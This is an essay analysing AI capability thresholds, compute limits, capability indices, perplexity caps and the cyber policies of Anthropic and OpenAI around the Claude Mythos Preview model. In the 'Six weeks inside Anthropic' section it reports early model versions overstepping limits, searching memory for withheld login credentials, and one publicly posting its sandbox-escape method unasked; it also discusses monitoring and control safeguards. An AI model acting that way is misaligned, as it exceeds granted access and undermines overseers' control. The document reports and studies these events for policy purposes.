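In October 2026, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted began to circulate in Congress. It would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On December 7, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower SB 53's threshold to the same figure.

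Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that, besides changing the number, AB 1 would place independent evaluators inside companies, strengthen enforcement, and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. The state's Department of Justice is a sponsor. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill, expects its authors to fix some technical problems, and thinks its significant restrictions would fall only on the leading laboratories.

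David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. When the federal draft appeared, he warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, he added that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so he thinks a rule meant for the leaders could protect them from competition.

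The largest models may well use 10^27, but by McCandlish's account some frontier models used less than 10^26, which weakens the comparison with 10^27. Any of these smaller models that exceed the 10^25 threshold do so by less than a factor of ten. McCandlish gave only an upper limit, so one or two of them might also fall below 10^25.

Sacks is on firmer ground about who could cross the line. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then:

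10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 7 million chip-hours ≈ $14 million

A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million at the same price. Well-funded start-ups can raise $14 million for a training run, but far fewer can raise ten times as much. As chips become cheaper, more companies will be able to afford to cross a fixed threshold, which supports Sacks's use of "eventually". The forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* suggests that by the end of 2028 the lower threshold would cover roughly twice as many models as the higher one.

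How much a lower compute threshold would burden small companies depends on what the law requires of them. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with no more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a safety framework, and the civil penalties apply only to large developers. Sacks's objection would be much weaker if a new law lowered the threshold but kept these exemptions, and serious if the law required every company above 10^25 operations to host evaluators.

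The same exemptions would limit how well a lower threshold could catch narrow jumps. A start-up that crossed 10^25 FLOP and built an unusually good exploit-writing model would have to disclose the model's languages, but not test its cyber skill. To detect the jump, a law would have to require every developer above the threshold to run at least a short test of each dangerous skill. It could reserve expensive measures, such as resident evaluators, for models that scored high on those tests. Small companies would then face some extra cost, but much less than Sacks fears.

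A lower threshold would also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. If Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain each year is right, AB 1 would restore roughly the coverage that SB 53 had soon after Newsom signed it, and the Legislature would have to cut the threshold tenfold again the following year to keep that coverage. If progress is as slow as Gundlach and colleagues' results imply, the lower threshold would offset almost three years of efficiency gains. California's yearly review should help officials notice when the threshold is out of date, but each change will require a new law.

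## Would an index of general capability have shown the jump?

Legislators use training compute mainly as a stand-in for ability, so a regulator might prefer to measure ability itself. A general-capability index does this by combining a model's results on many tests into one number. Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and compares it to an IQ test because it is meant to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks.

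Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which rose unusually fast with Claude Mythos Preview. But that model had improved in many fields at once. If it had made a jump only in writing exploits, the index would probably have barely moved.

### From many tests to one number

A plain average of test scores would be unfair, because a model that took only easy tests would look better than one that took hard ones. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, corrects for this. It estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. A logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, links the three:

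expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Here e is about 2.718. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability, and it is steeper when the tasks are more similar in difficulty.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. After the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, Epoch AI found, the best score rose by about 14 points a year. Suppose that two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 150, but one has a slope of 0.2 and the other a slope of 0.05:

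| Model's ability | Score on the steep benchmark | Score on the shallow benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2% | 27% |
| 140 | 12% | 38% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 160 | 88% | 62% |
| 170 | 98% | 73% |

The calculation also works in reverse, so a new model that scores 88 percent on the steep benchmark probably has an ability of about 160. Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. Epoch AI scores only models with results from at least four benchmarks. In November 2026 it switched to a Bayesian statistical method, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

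The formula also explains why saturated benchmarks are of little use. One extra point of ability adds about 5 percentage points to the score near the middle of the steep benchmark, but only about a third of a percentage point at an ability of 170. Models at 170 and 180 are almost nine months of progress apart, but they would score 98 percent and nearly 100 percent, a difference that a couple of faulty questions could hide.

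### What happens to a leap in one field

Suppose an index is the plain average of ten domains with equal weight. A model leaps 12 months ahead of trend in cyber and stays on trend in the other nine:

(12 + 9 × 0) ÷ 10 = 1.2 months

At 14 points a year, 1.2 months of progress equals 1.4 points, which is less than the usual uncertainty about a single model's score. For example, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 140.9 to 143.7. A model would have to jump 30 months ahead in cyber for the average to come out even three months ahead.

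The real index differs from a plain average in ways that can make a leap in one field more or less visible. It combines benchmarks rather than domains, so a field's influence depends on how many tests people have built for it and how many of those Epoch AI has collected. The original collection was probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" also acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. If someone split the only cyber benchmark in a plain average of ten, the same 12-month leap would move the average by 24 ÷ 11, or about 2.2 months, even though the model had answered no new questions. If someone instead added four new cyber benchmarks on which the model was also 12 months ahead, the average would move by 60 ÷ 14, or about 4.3 months.

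The index also gives more weight to benchmarks that reveal more about a model's ability, which for a leading model are the hard ones. A difficult new exploit benchmark could therefore have a large effect on such a model's score. Saturated benchmarks, such as the public cyber benchmarks of early April 2026, would have almost no effect, so an index that included them would still have understated Mythos Preview's leap.

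Epoch AI warns that specialised models may get low scores "despite being very capable within their domain". AlphaFold 2 would have had no score at all, because it could not have taken four of these benchmarks.

These weaknesses matter less when a model's abilities rise together, as they usually do. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the fitted curves accounted for 71 percent of the variation in scores on average, even though the method describes each model with one number. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

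A narrow jump should appear as an exception of this kind. Suppose the index predicts that a model will score 40 percent on an exploit benchmark with a slope of 0.2, and the model scores 80 percent. The index would predict that score for a model with about 9 more points of ability, or nearly eight months of progress. The overall index might barely change, but the gap between the predicted and actual scores would be obvious. To find that gap, somebody would have to run a hard enough exploit benchmark and look at its result separately, which amounts to testing one domain.

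### Anthropic's version and the slope-ratio test

Anthropic introduced its version of the index, the AECI, in the system card for Mythos Preview. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. To check whether progress had sped up, Anthropic borrowed a test from "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks". The test splits the trend at a chosen date, the breakpoint, and compares the two parts:

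slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint ÷ points gained per year before it

A ratio of 1 means that the pace did not change. The original study counted a ratio above 2 as an acceleration and tested the method on simulated data. When simulated progress doubled in speed, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations in which the pace had not changed, and this false-positive rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent depending on the conditions. On real data, the speed-up of April 2024 had a ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold.

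For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, gives the rates behind them:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The pace before the breakpoint is almost the same in both rows. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6, so with the later breakpoint the whole gain falls within those two months. With the earlier breakpoint, the gain is spread over a longer period that includes an ordinary release. A regulator who required a ratio above 2 would have raised an alarm only with the later breakpoint.

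The ratio also depends on launch dates. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the rate after Opus 4.6 would have been about half as high, at 34 points a year, and the ratio would have been just over 2. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, so the announcement date was a fairly arbitrary date to plot.

The scores are also uncertain. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so even a large difference in ability would change its scores on them only slightly. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, and the results for Mythos Preview varied widely. The company named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could give the model's strengths more or less weight. "Over Eight Months of Progress in Two" adds that Anthropic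 may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks than to public ones, which would inflate the scores.

Months ahead of trend are less sensitive to the breakpoint. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models, which rose by 13.6 points a year:

5.8 ÷ 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years ≈ 5 months

Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1 point above the same line, or less than a month ahead, which Anthropic treated as on trend. The slope-ratio test works best for lasting changes of pace, and it can make a one-time step look like the start of a much faster trend. Anthropic said it did not know whether the new slope would continue.

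### Why Mythos Preview was an easy test

Anthropic used the index to judge whether AI was speeding up AI research, which its safety policy treats as a separate danger. The company reasoned that if general progress had not accelerated, AI could not have accelerated it. It could therefore rule out such an effect if the index kept rising at the same rate, and would need to investigate if the index rose faster.

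The index did rise faster, so Anthropic investigated. It interviewed the researchers behind the gains and concluded that AI had not helped them much. It also surveyed technical staff, who estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thought this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because research also needs computing power. The investigation did not lead to any new cyber test or safeguard. Anthropic found the jump in exploit development through separate tests, such as the one on Firefox.

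If AI made AI research much faster, general ability should rise faster too, so a steady index is decent evidence that this has not happened. The company's reasoning would not work for cyber, because a model can get much better at writing exploits without becoming much better at anything else, and the index could stay steady through such a jump.

Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of trend on Anthropic's general-capability index and about seven months ahead on Epoch AI's cyber index. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's trend line covers its own models, while Epoch AI's covers the leading models of several companies. The two-month difference is also well within the uncertainty of the cyber estimate, so these figures do not clearly show that exploit development improved more than general ability.

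They do show how little the cyber jump could have contributed to the general index. In a plain average of ten domains, a seven-month lead in cyber alone would put the model 0.7 months ahead overall. Opus 4.7 was about 0.9 months ahead, and Anthropic regarded that as normal. For the average to come out five months ahead, the other nine domains would have to be almost five months ahead too:

(7 + 9 × 4.8) ÷ 10 ≈ 5 months

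These figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic's index is not a plain average. But if Anthropic had built a model that wrote exploits as well as Mythos Preview and was ordinary at everything else, its general score could easily have been close to Opus 4.7's. The index rose in April because Mythos Preview was better at many things, so the model was an easy test for such an index.

A general alarm would still have been useful, because a regulator would have known that a model was unusually strong before anyone had guessed which of its skills was dangerous. It would also have cost little, since developers already run many of the benchmarks. But a five-month lead doesn't show what a model is good at, so the regulator would then have had to test each dangerous skill. Frequent false alarms are tolerable if each leads only to a week of extra tests, but they would be hard to defend if each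 stopped a company from releasing its model.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued on November 30, 2026, for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would agree on the limits together and put safeguards in place before each step up. The suggested yardstick was perplexity, a different general measure that Pachocki had recommended eight days earlier.

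Perplexity is calculated from a model's loss:

perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent, on average, to choosing between four equally likely tokens. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. This is an if-then commitment triggered by a level of general ability.

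Perplexity has two advantages over an index of benchmarks. Lorica observes that it has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A developer can also measure it as soon as pre-training ends, before the model has learned to use tools or carry out long tasks. "Over Eight Months of Progress in Two" quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Mythos Preview's gains came largely from bigger or better pre-training. If so, the model's perplexity probably fell sharply, and a limit on perplexity might have held it back before anybody could test its exploits.

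Perplexity would be much less useful for detecting a narrow jump, because it dilutes a gain in one field far more than an average of ten domains does. In the earlier example, the model's loss halves on text about software attacks, which makes up one token in 10,000 of its test data. Its perplexity falls from 7.389 to 7.388.

Perplexity does not register gains made after pre-training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. If a skill had jumped during those years, an alarm based on perplexity would probably have missed it.

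*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki acknowledged. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, it does not correspond to evaluations that people can act on, it ignores advances outside pre-training, and nobody knows how low it can go. The lack of a link to evaluations matters most here. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A regulator who chose a limit would be guessing which skills models would gain before reaching it and which they would gain after.

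A developer could reduce the dilution by measuring perplexity on narrower material. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's published figures already come from code it kept out of training. A company could do the same with technical reports on software attacks. Ivanov found that models' perplexities on broad mixtures of web text, code and other data correlate strongly, while those on individual datasets sometimes correlate less well. A narrow dataset might therefore provide some extra information, but it would only show how well the model predicts descriptions of attacks, before reinforcement learning has taught it to carry them out.

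Altman and Brockman's phrase "relative to people" is also hard to apply because a model can be far better than people at one task and worse at the next. A leap in exploit development would hardly count toward a limit on average ability, while a limit on a model's best skill would catch every chess program. A workable limit would have to specify which skills matter and how much better than people a model may be at each, making it a set of domain thresholds.

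### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's figures show that a limit based on loss could miss a large gain in general ability. GPT-4o and o3 had almost identical losses, but the gain from one to the other on Anthropic's index equaled about a year and a half of progress at the usual rate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models gained 10 points between versions 3.5 and 3.7, also with almost no change in loss, according to 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary on the exchange. If general ability can rise that far with almost no change in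 loss, a single skill can too.

Kaplan also warned that a limit on pre-training, meant to slow AI down, would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. This could also make narrow jumps more common, because reinforcement learning works best on checkable tasks such as exploit development. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could still improve its models by training them harder on such tasks, which might make AI progress less even.

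Kaplan wanted to replace loss with several measures, including general capability after all training is complete and a model's tendency to evade monitoring. Measuring the finished model would correct perplexity's biggest fault, which is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. But a general score would still dilute a leap in one field. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to make an existing model 12 months better at writing exploits and changes nothing else. The model's perplexity stays the same, and its general score rises by about a month if cyber makes up a tenth of the index.

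Larsen and colleagues also see serious problems with a perplexity limit, but support it anyway. They point out that developers could cheat, since a model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and might still be extremely capable. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit kept them from using. If the limit were later relaxed, or a company broke it, those algorithms could produce very rapid progress. That progress would probably affect many skills at once, so a general index should show it, but perhaps only after the new model existed.

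They want AI progress to slow down, and they support the limit because they think it would help even if it could not identify dangerous models. Ivanov found that open models kept up about half their usual pace without any improvement in prediction. If leading closed models behave the same way, a strict limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Software makers would then have more time to repair vulnerabilities before models learned to exploit them, but they would still need a separate test to find out when a particular model had learned to do so.

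## Did the companies' own safety frameworks respond to the jump?

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release largely because the model was so good at attacking software, but its main safety policy did not require this. In a footnote to the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy had no threshold for exploit development, which had moved about seven months ahead of trend.

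OpenAI did have a written cyber threshold, and had applied it to one of its own models two months before Anthropic's announcement.

### What the frameworks said about cyberattacks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied until February 2026, set capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, and named safeguards that a model would need after crossing them. It set no threshold for cyberattacks, but listed "the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" as a matter for "ongoing assessment". One example was finding chains of zero-days, which are vulnerabilities not yet known to the software's maker.

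The company promised to test for this ability, though it could do so after release. It would report any notable results and consider giving different users different levels of access to models with advanced cyber skills. It hoped to set a threshold in a later version.

The next version had none. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and a lightly edited version 3.1 on April 2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has four thresholds:

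- helping people with basic scientific training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- helping expert teams to make new ones, with the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19
- opportunities for AI systems to commit serious sabotage
- automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams

Anthropic revised its scaling policy again in late April and in May, after announcing Mythos Preview. Its summaries of those two revisions mention no cyber threshold. The company handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it may have had written cyber rules outside the scaling policy.

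OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of cyber capability. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a model as "High", the lower level, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model can do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model is "Critical" if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards for a "Critical" model while it is still in development.

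The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a critical capability level for models that help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe additional harm. Google's early-warning tests for this have an alert threshold below the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold in 2025 without reaching the critical level. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

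### Six weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect. The model had shown signs of very strong general abilities during training, and this worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before giving staff wide access. The reviewers checked whether the model would damage internal systems and were satisfied that it would not.

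They missed a good deal. Anthropic later reported a few dozen significant incidents from internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. Some of these versions searched computer memory for login details that the company had deliberately kept from them. In one test, a version escaped from a closed environment as instructed, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic admits that when it gave staff access to these versions, it did not know how much risk they posed. Its automated checks could not easily imitate the long sessions on networked computers in which the problems arose.

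The scaling policy did not require the tests that revealed the jump in exploit development. Specialists ran them separately on real software, and the model found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and browsers. Based on these results, Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for a general release and restricted it to selected partners. No score triggered this decision, which Anthropic announced on April 7, six weeks after staff had started using the model.

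Anthropic also described how it would treat later models with strong cyber skills, and this plan did separate exploit development from vulnerability detection. Anthropic planned to block requests for things that hardly anyone needs for honest purposes, such as computer worms, and most requests in a second group that includes exploit development. It announced no plan to block vulnerability detection, which it placed in a third group where honest use is common. The plan resembles a domain threshold, but Anthropic did not define how strong a model's cyber skills had to be before the plan applied.

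Anthropic would not sell Mythos Preview, but when it assessed the model under each of its scaling policy's four thresholds, it judged that catastrophic risks "remain low". These decisions are compatible because the policy is about the most extreme harms, such as threats to human survival or to the stability of global systems. A wave of computer break-ins at hospitals and banks could be terrible and still fall outside the policy.

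### OpenAI's first "High" rating

When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it called the model "very capable" in cybersecurity but short of its "High" threshold, and predicted that models would reach that threshold "in the near future". OpenAI gave the next model in the series, GPT-5.2-Codex, the same rating. On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity.

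The company had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills, so it used one test for each:

| Skill | Test |
|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting serious vulnerabilities | Professional-level hacking competition challenges |
| Carrying out an attack from start to finish | Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks |
| Working consistently enough to repeat attacks or avoid detection | CVE-Bench, a set of real vulnerabilities in web applications |

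OpenAI set a pass mark, which it calls a canary threshold, for each of the three tests. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI rated the model "High" because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. It did not regard the results as proof, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the web vulnerabilities were fairly simple.

The model had not made a large jump. OpenAI reports that it matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the competition challenges. The older model had fallen short on consistency, and it scored 87 percent on CVE-Bench, compared with 90 percent for the new model. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, for 102 attempts, so the new model had about three more successes, which could easily be luck. A model crosses this kind of threshold when it reaches a set level, whether through a jump or another small improvement.

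An outside test suggests that OpenAI introduced its safeguards before its model could do the most worrying things. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.3-Codex was strong on well-defined tasks but completed none of the long attacks in CyScenarioBench, some of which Mythos Preview later managed. Irregular called the "High" rating a "conservative deployment posture".

The rating triggered those safeguards. *Cyber Safety*, an OpenAI guide for users of its coding tool, explains that the framework requires extra protection for a "High" model. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent the riskiest requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. Trusted users could get fuller access. OpenAI built on this approach for GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with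 protections for "High" cyber capability.

Requiring a model to pass all three tests can miss a jump in a single skill. A model might become superb at writing exploits but still be unable to navigate a simulated network. It would fail one canary threshold, and OpenAI could reasonably rate it below "High", even though a criminal gang could carry out the rest of the attack themselves. OpenAI's safety advisers and leaders also consider other evidence, so they could still raise the rating at their discretion.

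### Both policies put to the four questions

Mythos Preview was never subject to OpenAI's framework, but it is useful to ask what would have happened if OpenAI had built it.

| Question | Anthropic's policy, version 3.1 | OpenAI's framework, if it had applied |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: does it apply to the model? | Yes | Yes |
| Measurement: does it register the jump? | No, it has no cyber threshold | Only partly, since a weaker model was already "High" |
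| Timing: does it do so before harm is possible? | No rule sets a date for cyber tests | By launch, going by GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Obligation: must anyone act? | Publish an explanation | Add safeguards before release |

When Anthropic releases a "significantly more capable" model to the public, its policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the model changes the company's view of risk. For a model that only staff use, Anthropic promises a discussion within 30 days of finding that the model poses significant new risks, but a footnote says this includes only those connected with the four thresholds. If a model had improved only in exploit development, Anthropic could have used it internally for months without having to report on it to anyone.

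The February rewrite removed an explicit promise to test for dangerous cyber skills, just as the first model to show them on this scale was coming into use. It did not remove a binding cyber limit, because version 2.2 would not have held Mythos Preview back either.

Mythos Preview automated both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, so OpenAI's "High" level would have covered it. But GPT-5.3-Codex already had that rating. Under OpenAI's framework, the two models would have looked equally dangerous and needed the same class of safeguards. Once a developer's models have crossed one threshold, even rapid improvement triggers no further warning until they reach the next.

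The next threshold was "Critical", and it is debatable whether Mythos Preview reached it. It developed exploits for zero-days in major operating systems and browsers with very little human help, which sounds close to the definition. But Anthropic reports that an early version tested by outsiders found no new way out of a well-configured, up-to-date sandbox. A written threshold would have required OpenAI's staff to choose a rating, but they could have defended either one, so the decision would still have been hard.

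### Why Anthropic moved away from fixed levels

Anthropic's earlier policies were if-then commitments arranged in safety levels, each with stricter safeguards than the last. If the company could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as though it had crossed that threshold. Anthropic applied this principle to biological weapons in 2025 but never to cyberattacks. OpenAI followed the same principle with GPT-5.3-Codex.

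In version 3, the company shifted the emphasis to Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report describes what the models can do, how that could lead to catastrophe and which safeguards are in place. It also estimates the overall risk and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify it.

Part of the reason was that the tests were ambiguous, as Karnofsky had also acknowledged. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models helped with dangerous biology, but the results stayed unclear, and by the time such studies end, stronger models are available. The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but found that they moved slowly. Finally, one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for future models. The research organisation RAND had concluded that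 protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept its levels and defined the higher ones loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose. It also argued that if careful companies paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Version 3 of the policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations on its own.

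Risk Reports have an advantage over a fixed list of thresholds when a skill jumps unexpectedly, because they can include dangers the list's writers didn't think of. Cyberattacks could go into the next report without a change of policy. But the reports are three to six months apart, and Mythos Preview went from first internal use to public announcement in six weeks.

A more serious objection is that the company must give reasons in its report but can reach whatever conclusion it likes. Version 3.1 recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and Anthropic concedes that companies may differ greatly about what a good argument is. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They need the board of directors to approve a report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with other companies'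 models. Outside review is required only for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, and then only if the public version of the report leaves out important information.

The policy still contains some firm promises to delay. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and release until it can show that catastrophic risk is under control. But the policy defines "highly capable" by the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross that threshold, so its lead in writing exploits did not trigger the promise.

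### Did discretion work?

One can read the episode as a success for judgement. Anthropic noticed the danger and kept the model off the general market without having to invoke a rule. This was stricter than OpenAI's rule would have required, since OpenAI sells "High" models to the public with safeguards. A cyber threshold written in 2025 might have done harm, because it would probably have been based on benchmarks that Mythos Preview and its rivals soon saturated. Staff who could choose their own tests were able to use Firefox and live operating systems instead.

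Five days before the announcement, Anthropic also clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it.

But because the pause was voluntary, a less careful developer with the same policy could have sold the same model in April without breaking any of its commitments. Anthropic found the jump because it employs specialists in attacking software. A company without such a team could have run the standard benchmarks, seen high scores similar to those of other leading models, and sold the model without knowing about the jump.

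Anthropic's own judgement was not always reliable during those six weeks either. Its 24-hour review cleared a model that went on to misuse login details, and the company admits that late in its evaluations it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes does not. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company during the year, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The researchers and the coalition objected to Anthropic's conduct as a whole, and especially to its use of AI to build better AI, more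 than to its handling of Mythos Preview.

The second reading is stronger. A good decision by one company is weak evidence about what its competitors would do, and regulators have to plan for all of them. Anthropic's history also suggests that written requirements change behaviour. The company credits its old policy with pushing it to develop better filters against biological weapons, because the policy required them before it could release certain models. It had no such deadline for cyber safeguards, and when Mythos Preview arrived, it had to keep the model from the public while it developed them.

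Still, a written threshold is only as reliable as the tests used to check it. OpenAI's threshold worked reasonably well in February because the company could still find tests that its models had only just begun to pass, and because it chose to act when it was unsure whether a model had reached the threshold.

### The November pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had again held models back. He wrote that it had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous requests (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

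In the same essay, Amodei announced a delay in training, which is separate from the pause on releases and attracted more attention. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

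Amodei mentioned no written threshold when he explained the release pause. He wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", which is a judgement about what future models will need. In Version 3.1, Anthropic did set a minimum for one kind of filter, promising that its protections against chemical and biological weapons would stay at least as strong as the first generation. Amodei did not say that the filters had fallen below that minimum. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes the steps Anthropic has taken towards his proposed rules as "voluntary and unilateral".

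The pause has a clearer condition than the April decision did, because Amodei named what has to improve before releases resume. But he did not say how good the filters must be or who outside the company will check them, so Anthropic can end the pause whenever it is satisfied. Anthropic faced no obvious financial pressure against the pause. Nolan reports that its shares, which had begun trading earlier in the month, rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what would happen if a pause lasted a year and competitors took Anthropic's customers.

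Amodei now wants the law to set the kind of limits that Anthropic's policy lacked for cyberattacks. Ortutay quotes his call for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, disagrees with using such thresholds to slow AI down and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he supports giving governments the power to block dangerous releases. He expects officials to face disputed judgement calls because nobody can yet measure these risks well, but he thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own products.

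## How would a threshold for a single domain be designed?

To design a threshold for one domain, such as exploit development, a regulator or company has to choose the threat, what to measure, the score that triggers action, and what a developer must then do. It also has to decide how often to test, how hard the testers should try, and how far below the dangerous level to set the triggering score. That margin is the hardest to settle, because one wide enough to catch a jump like Claude Mythos Preview's would trigger action much too early when progress is ordinary.

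### Why watch the skill itself?

The argument for domain thresholds has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI models do harm through particular skills, such as writing exploits.
2. These skills can improve faster than general ability.
3. Safeguards take time to build.
4. Developers or regulators must therefore measure each dangerous skill directly, and early enough to have safeguards ready.

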